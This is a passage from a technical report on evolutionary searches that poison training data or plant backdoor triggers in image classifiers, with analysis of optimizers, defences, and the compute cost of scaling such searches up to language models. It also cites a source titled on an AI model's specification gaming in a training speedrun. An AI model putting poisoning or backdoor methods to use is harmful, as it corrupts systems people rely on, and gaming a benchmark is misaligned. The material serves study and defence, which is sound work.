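|---|---|---|
| Loss on corrupted images | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss on clean images | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Discriminator error *e* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fitness as printed in 2020 | −2.15 | 0 |
| Fitness in the dissertation | 4.55 | 0 |

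Maximizing the 2020 formula would select the harmless pattern, but error on clean test images rose over the generations in the reported searches, so the formula is probably a misprint. The dissertation also contains a step-by-step listing with a different first term, based on the probability the network assigns to the correct class on clean images. In that version the program minimizes both terms, which are again consistent with each other.

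### The bound behind the discriminator

The discriminator term comes from domain adaptation, the study of networks that train on one kind of data and then have to work on another. A theorem from that field limits how much worse the second result can be. Applied to this problem, it has the form

clean error ≤ corrupted error + *d* + β + sampling terms.

The divergence *d* measures how easily a classifier can tell the two kinds of data apart, and the search estimates it as 2(1 − 2*e*). This estimate is 0 when the discriminator can only guess (*e* = 0.5) and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The constant β is at least the lowest combined error that any one classifier can achieve on both kinds of data. The sampling terms shrink as the number of images grows.

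Chaudhury and Yamasaki reason that a larger *d* loosens this limit, so patterns that are easy to detect are more likely to fool the network. But a loose upper limit allows a high error rate without causing one. With *d* = 2, the theorem limits the error rate to 2 plus other positive terms, which is true of every network because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The term can also favour useless patterns. If every corrupted image had a white pixel in the same corner, whatever its class, the discriminator could separate corrupted images from clean ones perfectly. But the pixel would contain no information about the class, so the network would still have to learn shapes. The loss gap corrects for this, because such a pattern would do little damage.

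The dissertation reports that the term made convergence more stable, a smaller benefit than the intended reduction in generations. The final fitness was about the same without the term, and using it requires training a second classifier for every candidate.

### The house-number results

Chaudhury and Yamasaki ran the search with small networks and then used the resulting patterns to corrupt the training data for larger ones. The table shows accuracy on clean test images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers with ten classes, after 30 passes through the training data. Each figure is the average of three runs.

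| Training images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 1.0 | 92.3 ± 1.2 |
| One pixel, hand-designed | 91.8 ± 0.2 | 90.9 ± 1.8 | 91.0 ± 0.4 |
| One pixel, random | 30.3 ± 8.6 | 41.4 ± 8.9 | 36.3 ± 4.2 |
| One pixel, evolved | 31.3 ± 6.3 | 37.2 ± 10.4 | 32.1 ± 9.4 |
| Two pixels, evolved | 14.9 ± 2.4 | 18.4 ± 3.8 | 18.8 ± 4.7 |
| Five pixels, evolved | 9.3 ± 0.9 | 11.0 ± 0.3 | 16.1 ± 8.4 |

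The corruption worked on all three of these architectures, even though the search never trained any of them. With five pixels corrupted, ResNet-20 did no better than guessing.

The evidence that the search helps is much weaker. The random pixels come from the distribution where CMA-ES starts, so they show what the attack achieves before any optimization. They did slightly more damage than the evolved pixels on ResNet-20 and slightly less on the other two networks. If the ± figures are standard deviations, all three differences are smaller than their standard errors. This table does not support Chaudhury and Yamasaki's claim that their method consistently beats the random baseline.

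There is no random baseline for two or five pixels, so the drop to 14.9 and 9.3 percent could come from the search or from having more markers. The dissertation reprints the table without the random row, leaving only the comparison with the hand-designed pattern.

That comparison mostly shows the effect of data augmentation. During training, the program cropped the images at random, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to position. Cropping can easily remove a marker in the leftmost column, while most random positions are further from the edge. Chaudhury and Yamasaki attribute the advantage of random pixels over the hand-designed ones to augmentation, which probably also explains most of the advantage of the evolved pixels.

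The dissertation adds results for CIFAR-10. One evolved pixel reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 78.5 to 33.3 percent, and five reduced it to 14.5 percent. More pixels did not always lower accuracy further, as DenseNet-40's accuracy was 23.4 percent with two pixels and 24.6 percent with five. The table of these results has no random baseline either.

### Where the search made a difference

Another part of Chaudhury's dissertation tests the search better, by comparing random and evolved pixels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It reports results on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes. The table converts these to approximate percent accuracy on clean test images.

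| Pixels changed | MNIST, random | MNIST, evolved | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 11 | 39 | 24 |
| 2 | 39 | 11 | 37 | 22 |
| 5 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 21 |

With clean training images, accuracy was about 99 percent on MNIST and 91 percent on Fashion-MNIST. One evolved pixel lowered accuracy more than five random ones on both datasets. The dissertation gives no error ranges, but the gaps are large and are in the same direction in all six comparisons.

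Random and evolved markers were almost equally easy to learn. When Chaudhury pasted markers onto MNIST test images, the network followed a random marker about 93 percent of the time and an evolved one about 94 percent. The search must therefore have changed how the network behaves without a marker.

One way to do this is to leave a single class effectively unmarked, for example by giving it a black pixel in a part of the image that is always black. The network can then learn that an image without a visible marker belongs to that class. It would assign every clean image to that class, giving an accuracy of about 10 percent, close to the MNIST result. Chaudhury does not say whether the evolved patterns work this way.

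The comparison still favours CMA-ES in one respect, because the search can try many patterns and keep the best. A fairer baseline would train the same number of networks on random patterns and keep the best pattern. Without that baseline, the results show that selecting among patterns helps, but not that CMA-ES finds better patterns than random search.

It is also unclear why the advantage disappeared on house numbers. The larger networks and random cropping may have weakened patterns that the search had fitted to a small network. Noise in the scores may also have hidden the better patterns.

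Chaudhury also tried the search on medical images, using 8,616 training scans of retinas that were healthy or had one of three diseases. One evolved pixel per class raised a network's error on clean scans from almost zero to around 60 percent, compared with 75 percent for guessing. A DenseNet-121 trained this way recognized none of the scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and only 1 percent of those with diabetic macular oedema. Patterns with more pixels already had high fitness at the start of the search, while those with fewer pixels improved gradually. This is another reason not to attribute the two- and five-pixel results on SVHN to the search.

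For larger images, Chaudhury reused the positions found on CIFAR-10 instead of running a new search. He blurred them into a map of promising locations, enlarged the map, and sampled new positions from it. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, changing one pixel reduced accuracy to almost 50 percent. He did not compare these positions with uniformly random ones, so the test does not show whether the map helped.

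### SGD and Adam

The damage also depends on how the developer trains the network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients still change by sizeable amounts. Methods that rescale steps this way are called adaptive.

Chaudhury and Yamasaki found that SGD resisted the corruption much better than Adam on all their datasets. In the dissertation's results for MNIST with one evolved pixel, final accuracy on clean images was 43 percent with Adam, 55 percent with RMSProp (another adaptive method), 78 percent with plain SGD and 74 percent with SGD with momentum. On house numbers, plain SGD reached 92 to 93 percent, almost the same as with clean training data.

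The search used Adam, so it might have found patterns that work only against Adam. Chaudhury tested this by repeating the search on MNIST with SGD instead. Networks trained with SGD still did better than those trained with Adam, both on the resulting patterns and when he replaced the evolved pixels with random noise.

A more serious concern is that SGD may simply have learned more slowly. Accuracy on clean images often rose, then fell as training continued, so a slower method would look more robust if training stopped at the same point. On the retinal scans, the networks trained with SGD reached only 60 to 70 percent accuracy on their training data, while those trained with Adam reached nearly 100 percent.

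The learning rate had a similar effect. On MNIST, reducing SGD's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised accuracy on clean images from 76 to 91 percent when the attack changed one pixel, and from 48 to 83 percent when it changed five. The other methods also improved. Comparing the optimizers at equal training accuracy would show how much of SGD's advantage comes from slower learning.

Chaudhury also constructed an example where slower learning cannot explain the difference. Each item has a label *y* of +1 or −1, with slightly more positive labels than negative ones, and 503 features:

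- The first feature equals *y*, so it is all a classifier needs.
- The next two features are always 1.
- Each training item also has its own block of five features. A positive item has a single 1 in its block, and a negative item has five.

Clean test items have zeros in all the blocks. Building on a result by Ashia Wilson and colleagues, Chaudhury shows that adaptive methods end up with weights of equal size for all the features that matter. If that size is *c*, the score of a clean test item is

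*c*(*y* + 1 + 1) = *c*(*y* + 2).

This is positive for both labels, so every item is classified as positive. In the experiment, Adam and RMSProp got 52 percent of test items right and SGD got 100 percent. The example proves that adaptive methods can fail where SGD succeeds. But it may not explain the image results, because its distracting features are different for every training item, whereas the pixel attack gives a whole class the same marker.

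The shape of the loss function does not offer a clear explanation either. Researchers often suggest that networks generalize better when their parameters lie in a flat region, where small changes to them hardly affect the loss. In the 2020 paper, SGD ended in a sharper region than Adam, but in a later chapter of the dissertation, which used a different kind of plot, SGD ended in a flatter one.

Later research supports part of the finding. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024), in *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, summarize experiments in which networks trained with SGD were much more robust to altered inputs than networks trained with adaptive methods. Their paper *Understanding the Robustness Difference Between Stochastic Gradient Descent and Adaptive Gradient Methods* reports that the two kinds of network performed about equally well on ordinary test data. Natural images contain some frequencies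 irrelevant to the task, and networks trained with adaptive methods were sensitive to changes in them.

The results from Ma and colleagues fit the idea that adaptive methods make more use of irrelevant features. But they are only indirect evidence about corrupted training data, because Ma and colleagues altered the inputs to networks that were already trained.

### Defences against marked pixels

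Simple image processing can remove much of the effect. Chaudhury found that a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, restored some accuracy on CIFAR-10 because it erases isolated pixels. The filter also removed fine detail, so accuracy with clean training data fell slightly. Adding strong random noise to the training images helped when the attack changed only a few pixels, but not when it changed five.

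Standard methods for preventing overfitting were less effective. Random cropping, flipping and zooming helped when one pixel was changed, but not much when two or more were. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, had almost no effect.

Chaudhury's own defence requires the network's internal representation to retain enough information to reconstruct the whole image. A network that detects only the marker cannot do this. When one evolved pixel was used to corrupt the training data, the defence gave about 95 percent accuracy on clean MNIST images, compared with 11 percent under ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave about 76 percent, compared with 24 percent. When the training data was clean, the defence reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from about 91 to 86 percent.

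### Searching for a backdoor trigger

A backdoor attack corrupts training data to make the network assign a target class to any image that contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them all as the target class. The trained network should still classify clean images correctly.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, searched for triggers with simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a single current solution. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less often as the search continues. Qiao and colleagues call it a form of evolutionary algorithm, although unlike CMA-ES, it has no population and does not learn a search distribution.

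The trigger changes the strength of a few frequencies in the image. The search selects which frequencies to change and by how much. It is limited to low frequencies, which correspond to broad, smooth variations in brightness and colour. Its objective rewards effective triggers and penalises visible changes to the image or its frequency spectrum.

Scoring a trigger requires some training, but much less than in the pixel search. The program briefly retrains a partly trained network on data containing the candidate trigger, instead of starting from scratch each time. The score is therefore based on an approximation of the full training run.

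In the 2024 version of the paper, the final triggers worked on at least 99 percent of images across five datasets, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.55 percentage points on average. A hand-designed frequency trigger called FTrojan also worked on 99.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker can create an effective backdoor without a search. The low-frequency trigger was harder to see and much harder to remove. The table shows how often four triggers still worked on CIFAR-10 after image processing.

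| Trigger | No processing | Light blurring | Strong JPEG compression | Average of eight kinds of processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 98.8% | 15.1% | 92.6% | 74.0% |
| FTrojan | 99.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| Annealing, all frequencies | 99.7% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Annealing, low frequencies only | 99.9% | 98.5% | 75.9% | 94.1% |

Both annealing searches used the same settings, so the difference in their results comes from the frequencies they could change. Without the restriction, the search found a trigger no more durable than the hand-designed one. Blurring and compression mainly remove high frequencies, and Qiao and colleagues built this knowledge into the restricted search.

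The networks in these experiments learned the trigger even though they were trained with SGD, so SGD does not protect against every kind of corrupted training data. In the pixel attack, the labels are correct and a network can fit them by learning shapes. The labels on backdoor images do not match what the images show, so a network can fit them only by using the trigger or memorizing the images one by one.

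## How much does a search cost when every candidate needs a training run?

With default settings, CMA-ES takes about 3,500 evaluations to learn the shape of a search distribution over 40 variables. Those evaluations take a few seconds if each is a query, and 58 hours if each is a one-minute training run. Searches of this size are now practical when each evaluation means training a small image classifier or a language model with around 100 million parameters, or fine-tuning a larger language model. They require far too much compute when each evaluation means pretraining a large language model (its initial training on a huge collection of text).

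### The cost model

The computation in a search is the product of four numbers:

total training time = *G* × λ × *r* × *t*

The total training time is *G* × λ × *r* × *t*, where *G* is the number of generations, λ is the population size, *r* is the number of networks trained per candidate, and *t* is the time for one training run. With *M* machines, the elapsed time is at best this total divided by *M*.

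The training time *t* varies most between projects, from two seconds to months. It should include all the work of scoring a candidate, such as altering the images and testing the network. Chaudhury and Yamasaki also train a discriminator each time, which adds to *t*. The population size λ is small by default, and *r* is 1 unless the searcher repeats runs to reduce noise. The number of generations *G* is the hardest to predict. The usual stopping tests rarely work on noisy scores, so in practice the searcher divides the available time by λ × *r* × *t* and stops after that many generations.

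As an example, take an attack that changes two pixels in every training image, with a different pattern for each of ten classes. If the brightness is fixed, each pixel needs only a row and a column, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 variables. The default population size is 15, and the default learning rates for the covariance matrix are *c*₁ = 0.00117 and *c*_μ = 0.00312. The initial matrix then keeps 37 percent of its weight after

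1/(0.00117 + 0.00312) ≈ 233 generations,

or about 3,500 evaluations. This is roughly how far back the memory of the matrix goes, so a much shorter search learns little about how the pixel positions interact.

A shorter search can still be useful. On the noise-free sphere function, a well-tuned evolution strategy with 40 variables gets ten times closer to the optimum in about 370 evaluations, or 25 generations. If each evaluation requires a one-minute training run, that takes about six hours. Restarting from a new point takes most of that time again.

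### Running candidates in parallel

All the candidates in one generation can train at the same time, but the next generation has to wait for their ranking. The elapsed time is therefore

*G* × ceil(λ*r*/*M*) × *t*,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. With 15 candidates and one run each, eight machines need two rounds per generation. Fourteen machines also need two rounds, so the extra six save nothing, but a fifteenth cuts the time in half. A sixteenth would have no work to do.

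The searcher can use more machines by enlarging the population. With λ = 60, the covariance matrix's memory falls from 233 generations to 57, which is still about 3,400 evaluations in total.

| Time per evaluation | One machine, λ = 15 | 15 machines, λ = 15 | 60 machines, λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond (a query) | 3.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 1 minute | 58 hours | 3.9 hours | 57 minutes |
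| 1 hour | 146 days | 9.7 days | 2.4 days |

These times assume that all the machines are equally fast. A generation finishes only when its slowest run does, and rented servers differ in speed even when they have the same type of chip. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that a training program with an official time of around 82 seconds took 86 seconds on another provider's server with eight GPUs of the same type.

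Several GPUs can also share one training run, which reduces *t*. But they then have to exchange gradients at each step, so they usually train fewer candidates in the same time than they would by working on separate ones. Sharing makes more sense once every candidate in the generation has its own GPU, or when the network is too large for one GPU.

Parallel machines help much less in a search over thousands of variables. Learning a full matrix for 3,072 variables takes about 18 million evaluations, as calculated earlier. At one minute each, that is about 35 years on one machine. With 28 machines, one for each candidate in the default population, the 650,000 generations still take about 15 months. Those 3,072 variables describe only one full-image pattern for CIFAR-10. A separate pattern for each of the ten classes would need ten times as many variables and about a hundred times as many evaluations.

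### How much do training runs vary?

The cost model assumes that each evaluation gives a reliable score. On clean data this is often nearly true. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reports that test accuracy across ten networks of the same design had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points on handwritten digits, 0.10 on house numbers and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation reached 3.5 points on photographs of cats and dogs, so the reliability of a score depends on the dataset even without corruption.

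With corrupted data the spread can be much larger. In Chaudhury and Yamasaki's house-number results, it reached 8.6 points for ResNet-20 with one random pixel per image. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, but the six one-pixel results, across three networks and two kinds of pattern, give a combined standard deviation of 8.2 points. The spread was much smaller for two of the three networks once five pixels had pushed accuracy close to guessing. The noise therefore tends to be worst for patterns that do partial damage, which a search has to compare in order to improve.

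To see what this means for a search, suppose two patterns differ by *d* points in true accuracy and results vary by *s* points from run to run. If the program trains *r* networks on each pattern and averages the results, the standard error of the difference is *s*√(2/*r*). For the difference to equal two standard errors,

*r* = 8*s*²/*d*².

With *s* = 8.6 and *d* = 5, this gives 23.7, or about 24 runs per pattern. The averages would then have the right order about 98 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for one run each. Doing this for every candidate would raise the total from 3,500 training runs to 84,000. At one minute per run, that is an increase from 58 hours to 58 days.

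The required number of runs is proportional to the square of the noise. Jordan reports a spread of 0.14 points for clean CIFAR-10 training, and at that level one run of each network is enough to distinguish two that differ by 0.4 points.

Language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In djdumpling's tests of a 124-million-parameter model, the validation loss (the error in predicting unseen text) was about 3.28 and varied by about 0.0014 between runs. The project tried each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them, and ran most of the rest eight times. The final change lowered the average loss by 0.00076 over ten runs. By the formula above, each version would need about 27 runs for a difference that small to equal two standard errors. Ten runs were enough for the record attempt only because it had to beat a fixed threshold, and it did so by a wider margin.

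### Repeats or a larger population?

CMA-ES can make progress with many candidates in the wrong order, so it doesn't need 24 runs per candidate. With 15 candidates, the fourth-best gets a weight of 0.115 and the fifth-best 0.078, so swapping them hardly changes the new centre. Ranking the best candidate in the lower half is worse, because its weight falls from 0.345 to zero. But the next generation has new candidates with new scores, so the mistake isn't repeated. The covariance matrix is even less sensitive to ranking errors because it averages over hundreds of generations.

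A simplified calculation shows how much noise slows the search. Suppose fitness changes roughly linearly across the cloud of candidates, and let *d* now be the standard deviation of their true fitness within one generation. Noise then multiplies the expected progress of the centre by

*d*/√(*d*² + *s*²/*r*).

With *d* = 5, *s* = 8.6 and one run per candidate, this factor is 0.50, so the search makes half as much progress per generation as it would without noise. With 24 runs per candidate, the factor rises to 0.94, so each generation makes 1.9 times as much progress but takes 24 times as much computation.

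The searcher could spend the same computation on a population of 360 instead of 15. The factor stays at 0.50, but the centre averages over 24 times as many selected steps, which divides the random part of its movement by √24, or 4.9. The ratio of useful to random movement therefore rises 4.9-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for repeats. In this simplified model, repeats never do better than a larger population, and they nearly match it only when the noise is much larger than the differences between candidates.

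Pixel positions don't fit this model well because they are whole numbers. Once σ is well below one pixel, many candidates round to the same pattern, so enlarging the population amounts to repeating runs. Repeats also help if a training run occasionally fails completely, since taking the median of three runs discards one bad result.

Repeated training runs matter most when choosing the final pattern. Suppose a search scores 3,500 equally harmful patterns once each, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 8.6 points. The best score would still be about 30 points above the average by luck. Retraining 24 networks on each of the ten most promising patterns would add only 240 runs, or 7 percent, to the search.

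### How fast is training now?

One minute per run is a reasonable estimate for small image classifiers, though the fastest programs take much less time. *cifar10 airbench* (Jordan) lists 7 minutes for standard training of a ResNet-18 to 96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A program tuned for speed reaches the same accuracy in 27.3 seconds on one A100 GPU, and another reaches 94 percent in 2.59 seconds.

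*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a fastest time of 1.83 seconds for training to 94 percent accuracy. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, achieved it by starting training on images shrunk from 32 × 32 to 24 × 24 pixels. The evaluators measured the final program over 200 runs because earlier scores based on 4 to 16 runs were sometimes misleading.

At 1.83 seconds per run, the 40-variable search would take less than two hours on one GPU. The 18 million evaluations for 3,072 variables would take about 13 months instead of 35 years. These are best-case times, which require the search to keep one program running and change only the images. A search that starts a new program for each candidate also has to load the data and compile the code every time, which can easily take longer than two seconds.

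Corrupted data may also affect a network differently under the fastest training programs than under ordinary training. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens a one-pixel marker. The 2.59-second program uses the Muon optimizer, while Chaudhury and Yamasaki's search used Adam, and the damage depends strongly on the optimizer. Anyone who wants patterns that work under ordinary training would have to retest the best ones with that slower method.

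Training small language models has sped up even more. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on a server with eight H100 GPUs. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at about 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. By March 2026 it was about 86 seconds, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It fell to 81 seconds in May and later to 39.9 seconds.

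In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reduced the training time to 6.7 seconds. Most of the speedup comes from a lookup table of which words, or pieces of words, follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. A candidate that corrupts the text could also change the table, so its score would partly measure the damage to the table. The 39.9-second record is a better guide for a corruption search, although its model also contains a large table of word sequences.

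Other kinds of model have had similar speedups. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many artificial tables, then used to make predictions from tables of data. Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026), in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, report that the best training time for a small one fell from 74 minutes to 0.92 minutes on one GPU.

Larger language models take hours to train. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports training a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. A copy of his project's documentation on Mintlify gives a more recent training time of 2.76 hours.

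Fine-tuning adapts an existing model and takes much less computation than pretraining. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In a 2026 speed contest run by the Hugging Face user vineeth98, the best time to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics fell from 11 minutes 57 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds on one GPU. For a 70-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA lists a LoRA run of 24 seconds on 512 GPUs, or 3.4 GPU-hours per candidate.

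### Earlier searches that trained thousands of networks

Searches of this size have been run before. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google looked for better network designs by training 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, up to 800 at a time, each on its own GPU. Few laboratories could do that at the time. Jordan's 27-second program could train the same number of networks in about four days on one GPU, though the program couldn't train every design they tried.

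Google's AutoAugment search of 2018 is closer to data corruption, though it aimed to raise accuracy rather than lower it. Each candidate was a recipe for rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering the training images, and its score was the accuracy of a network trained on the altered images. The search scored about 15,000 recipes in roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, or 20 GPU-minutes each, and even that required using a small network and only 4,000 training images.

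Later architecture searches avoided most of the training by letting candidate networks share parameters. Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021), in *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, ran one such search for 300 passes through CIFAR-10 in 18 to 36 hours on a single GPU, sometimes an inexpensive consumer model. They cite evidence that sharing parameters makes the ranking of candidates less accurate.

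In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks looking for better ways to train the 124-million-parameter speedrun model. They completed about 10,000 training runs in about 14,000 hours of H200 GPU time, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. That is nearly three times as many runs as the 40-variable example needs. The project shows that a company can afford this much retraining. It doesn't show that CMA-ES would have used the runs well, because the agents chose each experiment by reading papers and earlier results.

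### Which model sizes are practical?

The table multiplies each of these training times by the search's 3,500 evaluations, assuming one run per candidate and one candidate at a time. The corruption has only 40 variables, whatever the size of the model.

| Training run | GPUs | Time per run | Whole search | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to 94%, fastest program | 1 | 1.83 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
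| CIFAR-10 to 96%, fast program | 1 | 27.3 seconds | 27 hours | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 to 96%, standard ResNet-18 | 1 | 7 minutes | 17 days | 410 |
| Small tabular foundation model | 1 | 55 seconds | 54 hours | 54 |
| Language model, 124 million parameters | 8 | 39.9 seconds | 39 hours | 310 |
| Language model at GPT-2 level | 8 | 2.76 hours | 13 months | 77,000 |
| LoRA, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1 minute 44 seconds | 4.2 days | 100 |
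| LoRA, 70 billion parameters | 512 | 24 seconds | 23 hours | 12,000 |

Karpathy's figures work out to $3 per H100-hour. At that rate, the search costs about $930 for the 124-million-parameter model and $230,000 for a model at GPT-2 level, though these estimates are rough because GPU-hours on different chips are not equivalent. One person could pay for most of the searches over small image classifiers.

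Fine-tuning is the practical option for models with billions of parameters. A search that fine-tunes the same pretrained model for every candidate would only find ways to corrupt the fine-tuning data. It would also need test runs to measure how much results vary on corrupted data, because none of these fine-tuning records include that information.

Pretraining becomes expensive quickly because larger models also need more text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. The computation therefore grows with the square of the model's size. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the estimates are:

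| Parameters | GPU-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 3,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | $2.50 | $8,750 |
| 1 billion | 83 | $250 | $875,000 |
| 10 billion | 8,300 | $25,000 | $87 million |

Developers usually train released models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so matching their training would take more compute. NVIDIA's pretraining benchmarks are much shorter, taking 5.2 minutes on 512 GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters and 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs for one with 405 billion. These runs stop at a set target long before the model would be ready for release, but 3,500 runs of the larger benchmark would still take about 3 million GPU-hours.

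A well-funded laboratory can therefore afford to pretrain a model for every candidate only up to around 1 billion parameters. Searching on smaller models is affordable, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. METR warns that the factors that matter when training a model with 124 million parameters probably differ a lot from those that matter above 100 billion. Testing a corruption pattern found on a small model would take at least one full training run of the large one.

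## How can the number or price of training runs be reduced?

Avoiding the search altogether saves the most. The one-pixel shortcut chooses a pixel for each class from simple statistics of the images. It takes about 30 seconds, trains no networks, and in separate experiments lowered accuracy further than the patterns found with CMA-ES. When a search needs training runs, a model that predicts their results can cut the number of runs by a factor of two or three, and shorter or smaller runs can cut the time per candidate by a factor of ten or more. These savings depend on ranking the candidates correctly, which is difficult when training results are noisy.

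### Predicting scores instead of training

A fitness surrogate is a cheap model that learns from the candidates already scored and predicts how new ones would do. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates*, designed one for CMA-ES, called ACM-ES. CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates, so their surrogate learns only the order too. It looks for a function *F* that satisfies

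*F*(*x*₁) < *F*(*x*₂) < … < *F*(*x*_N),

where *x*₁ is the best of *N* scored points, *x*₂ the next best, and so on. It judges how similar two points are with the current covariance matrix *C*, so it benefits from whatever CMA-ES has learned about the function's shape.

With 20 variables and the default population of 12, one generation works as follows:

1. Draw 500 trial points from the search distribution and rank them all with the surrogate.
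2. Choose 12 of them as the generation's candidates, mostly from near the top of the ranking.
3. Evaluate the top-ranked point and three others, drawn from a wider range of ranks. In a corruption search, this means training four networks instead of 12.
4. Update the search distribution, add the four new scores to the archive, and refit the surrogate.

Simply taking the best 12 of the 500 would give points that are too alike. CMA-ES needs some variety among its candidates to adapt *C*, and without it the search can converge too early.

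The tests included functions with 40 variables, as many as the two-pixel attack in the previous section. ACM-ES evaluated five points per generation, and ordinary CMA-ES evaluated 15. The table shows the average number of evaluations needed to reach the target.

| Function | CMA-ES | ACM-ES | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock, a curved valley | 82,043 | 49,750 | 1.6 times |
| Schwefel, a badly scaled quadratic | 22,400 | 13,440 | 1.7 times |
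| Ellipsoid | 69,642 | 33,602 | 2.1 times |
| Sphere with noise | 7,023 | 2,409 | 2.9 times |
| Ackley, many small dips | 12,084 | 3,690 | 3.3 times |

Reductions of this size would shorten the 58-hour search to between 18 and 36 hours on one machine. With 15 machines, the surrogate could make the search slower, because ten machines would be idle in each generation and ACM-ES needed more generations than CMA-ES on every function except Ackley. On Rosenbrock it needed 1.8 times as many.

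ACM-ES also did badly on Rastrigin, the bowl with regularly spaced dips. With five variables, it reached the target in 30 percent of runs, compared with 75 percent for CMA-ES. Loshchilov and colleagues attribute this to ACM-ES converging faster to poor local optima.

### Quadratic surrogates

Another surrogate, lq-CMA-ES, fits a quadratic function to the scores. According to the CMA-ES software documentation, the model starts as linear, then adds a squared term for each variable, and finally includes the interactions between variables. In each generation, the program evaluates at least one candidate. If the model's ranking agrees well with the true scores, the model estimates the remaining scores. If not, the program evaluates more candidates, bringing the total to 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on.

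This can save much more than ACM-ES does. In an example on the CMA-ES website, the search minimized the ten-variable Rosenbrock function in 977 generations of ten candidates, but evaluated only 1,177 of the 9,770 candidates.

The full model has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 66 for ten variables and 861 for 40. At one minute per training run, collecting 861 scores takes over 14 hours. With 512 variables the model has 131,841 coefficients, about five times the 26,400 evaluations in the master-face search described earlier. Friedlander and colleagues also tried lq-CMA-ES in that search. On Dlib, its best face matched 6.1 percent of people, compared with 16.3 percent for ordinary CMA-ES and 4.7 percent for random search.

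Fitting a model to fitness values also removes one advantage of CMA-ES, which is that cubing the fitness doesn't change the search. *Rank-based Linear-Quadratic Surrogate Assisted CMA-ES* (Gharafi, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) fits the quadratic to ranks instead. This version beat CMA-ES with a few exceptions but did worse than lq-CMA-ES. Another version, which maintained both models, matched or exceeded lq-CMA-ES on transformed problems.

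### When noise hides a good surrogate

Some methods search for several generations using only the surrogate. *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* alternates between several such generations and one generation of true evaluations. Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, do the same with five small neural networks. They decide how long to rely on the networks using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of candidate pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

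| Correlation with the latest true scores | Generations without true evaluations |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 1 |
| Below 0.45 | 0 |

At best, the search then evaluates one generation in five. Zim and Holeňa report that the method performs competitively with existing surrogate methods on noiseless functions with two to ten variables.

This rule would fail if training runs were noisy. Suppose the candidates' true accuracy varies by 5 points within a generation and results vary by 8.6 points from run to run, as in the previous section's example. Even a surrogate that predicted true accuracy perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.34 with the measured scores, on average. The program would usually reject the surrogate and keep training a network for every candidate. The noisy sphere function in the ACM-ES tests was much easier because, with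 40 variables, the noise was only about 8 percent of the function's value and shrank as the search approached the optimum.

### Starting from an earlier search

CMA-ES spends much of a short search learning where to look and how to shape its cloud. If the searcher has already solved a similar problem, those results can supply a better starting distribution. Nomura, Watanabe and colleagues (2020), in *Warm Starting CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization*, take the best 10 percent of the candidates from the earlier problem and compute

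*m* = their average,

Σ = α²*I* + their covariance matrix around that average.

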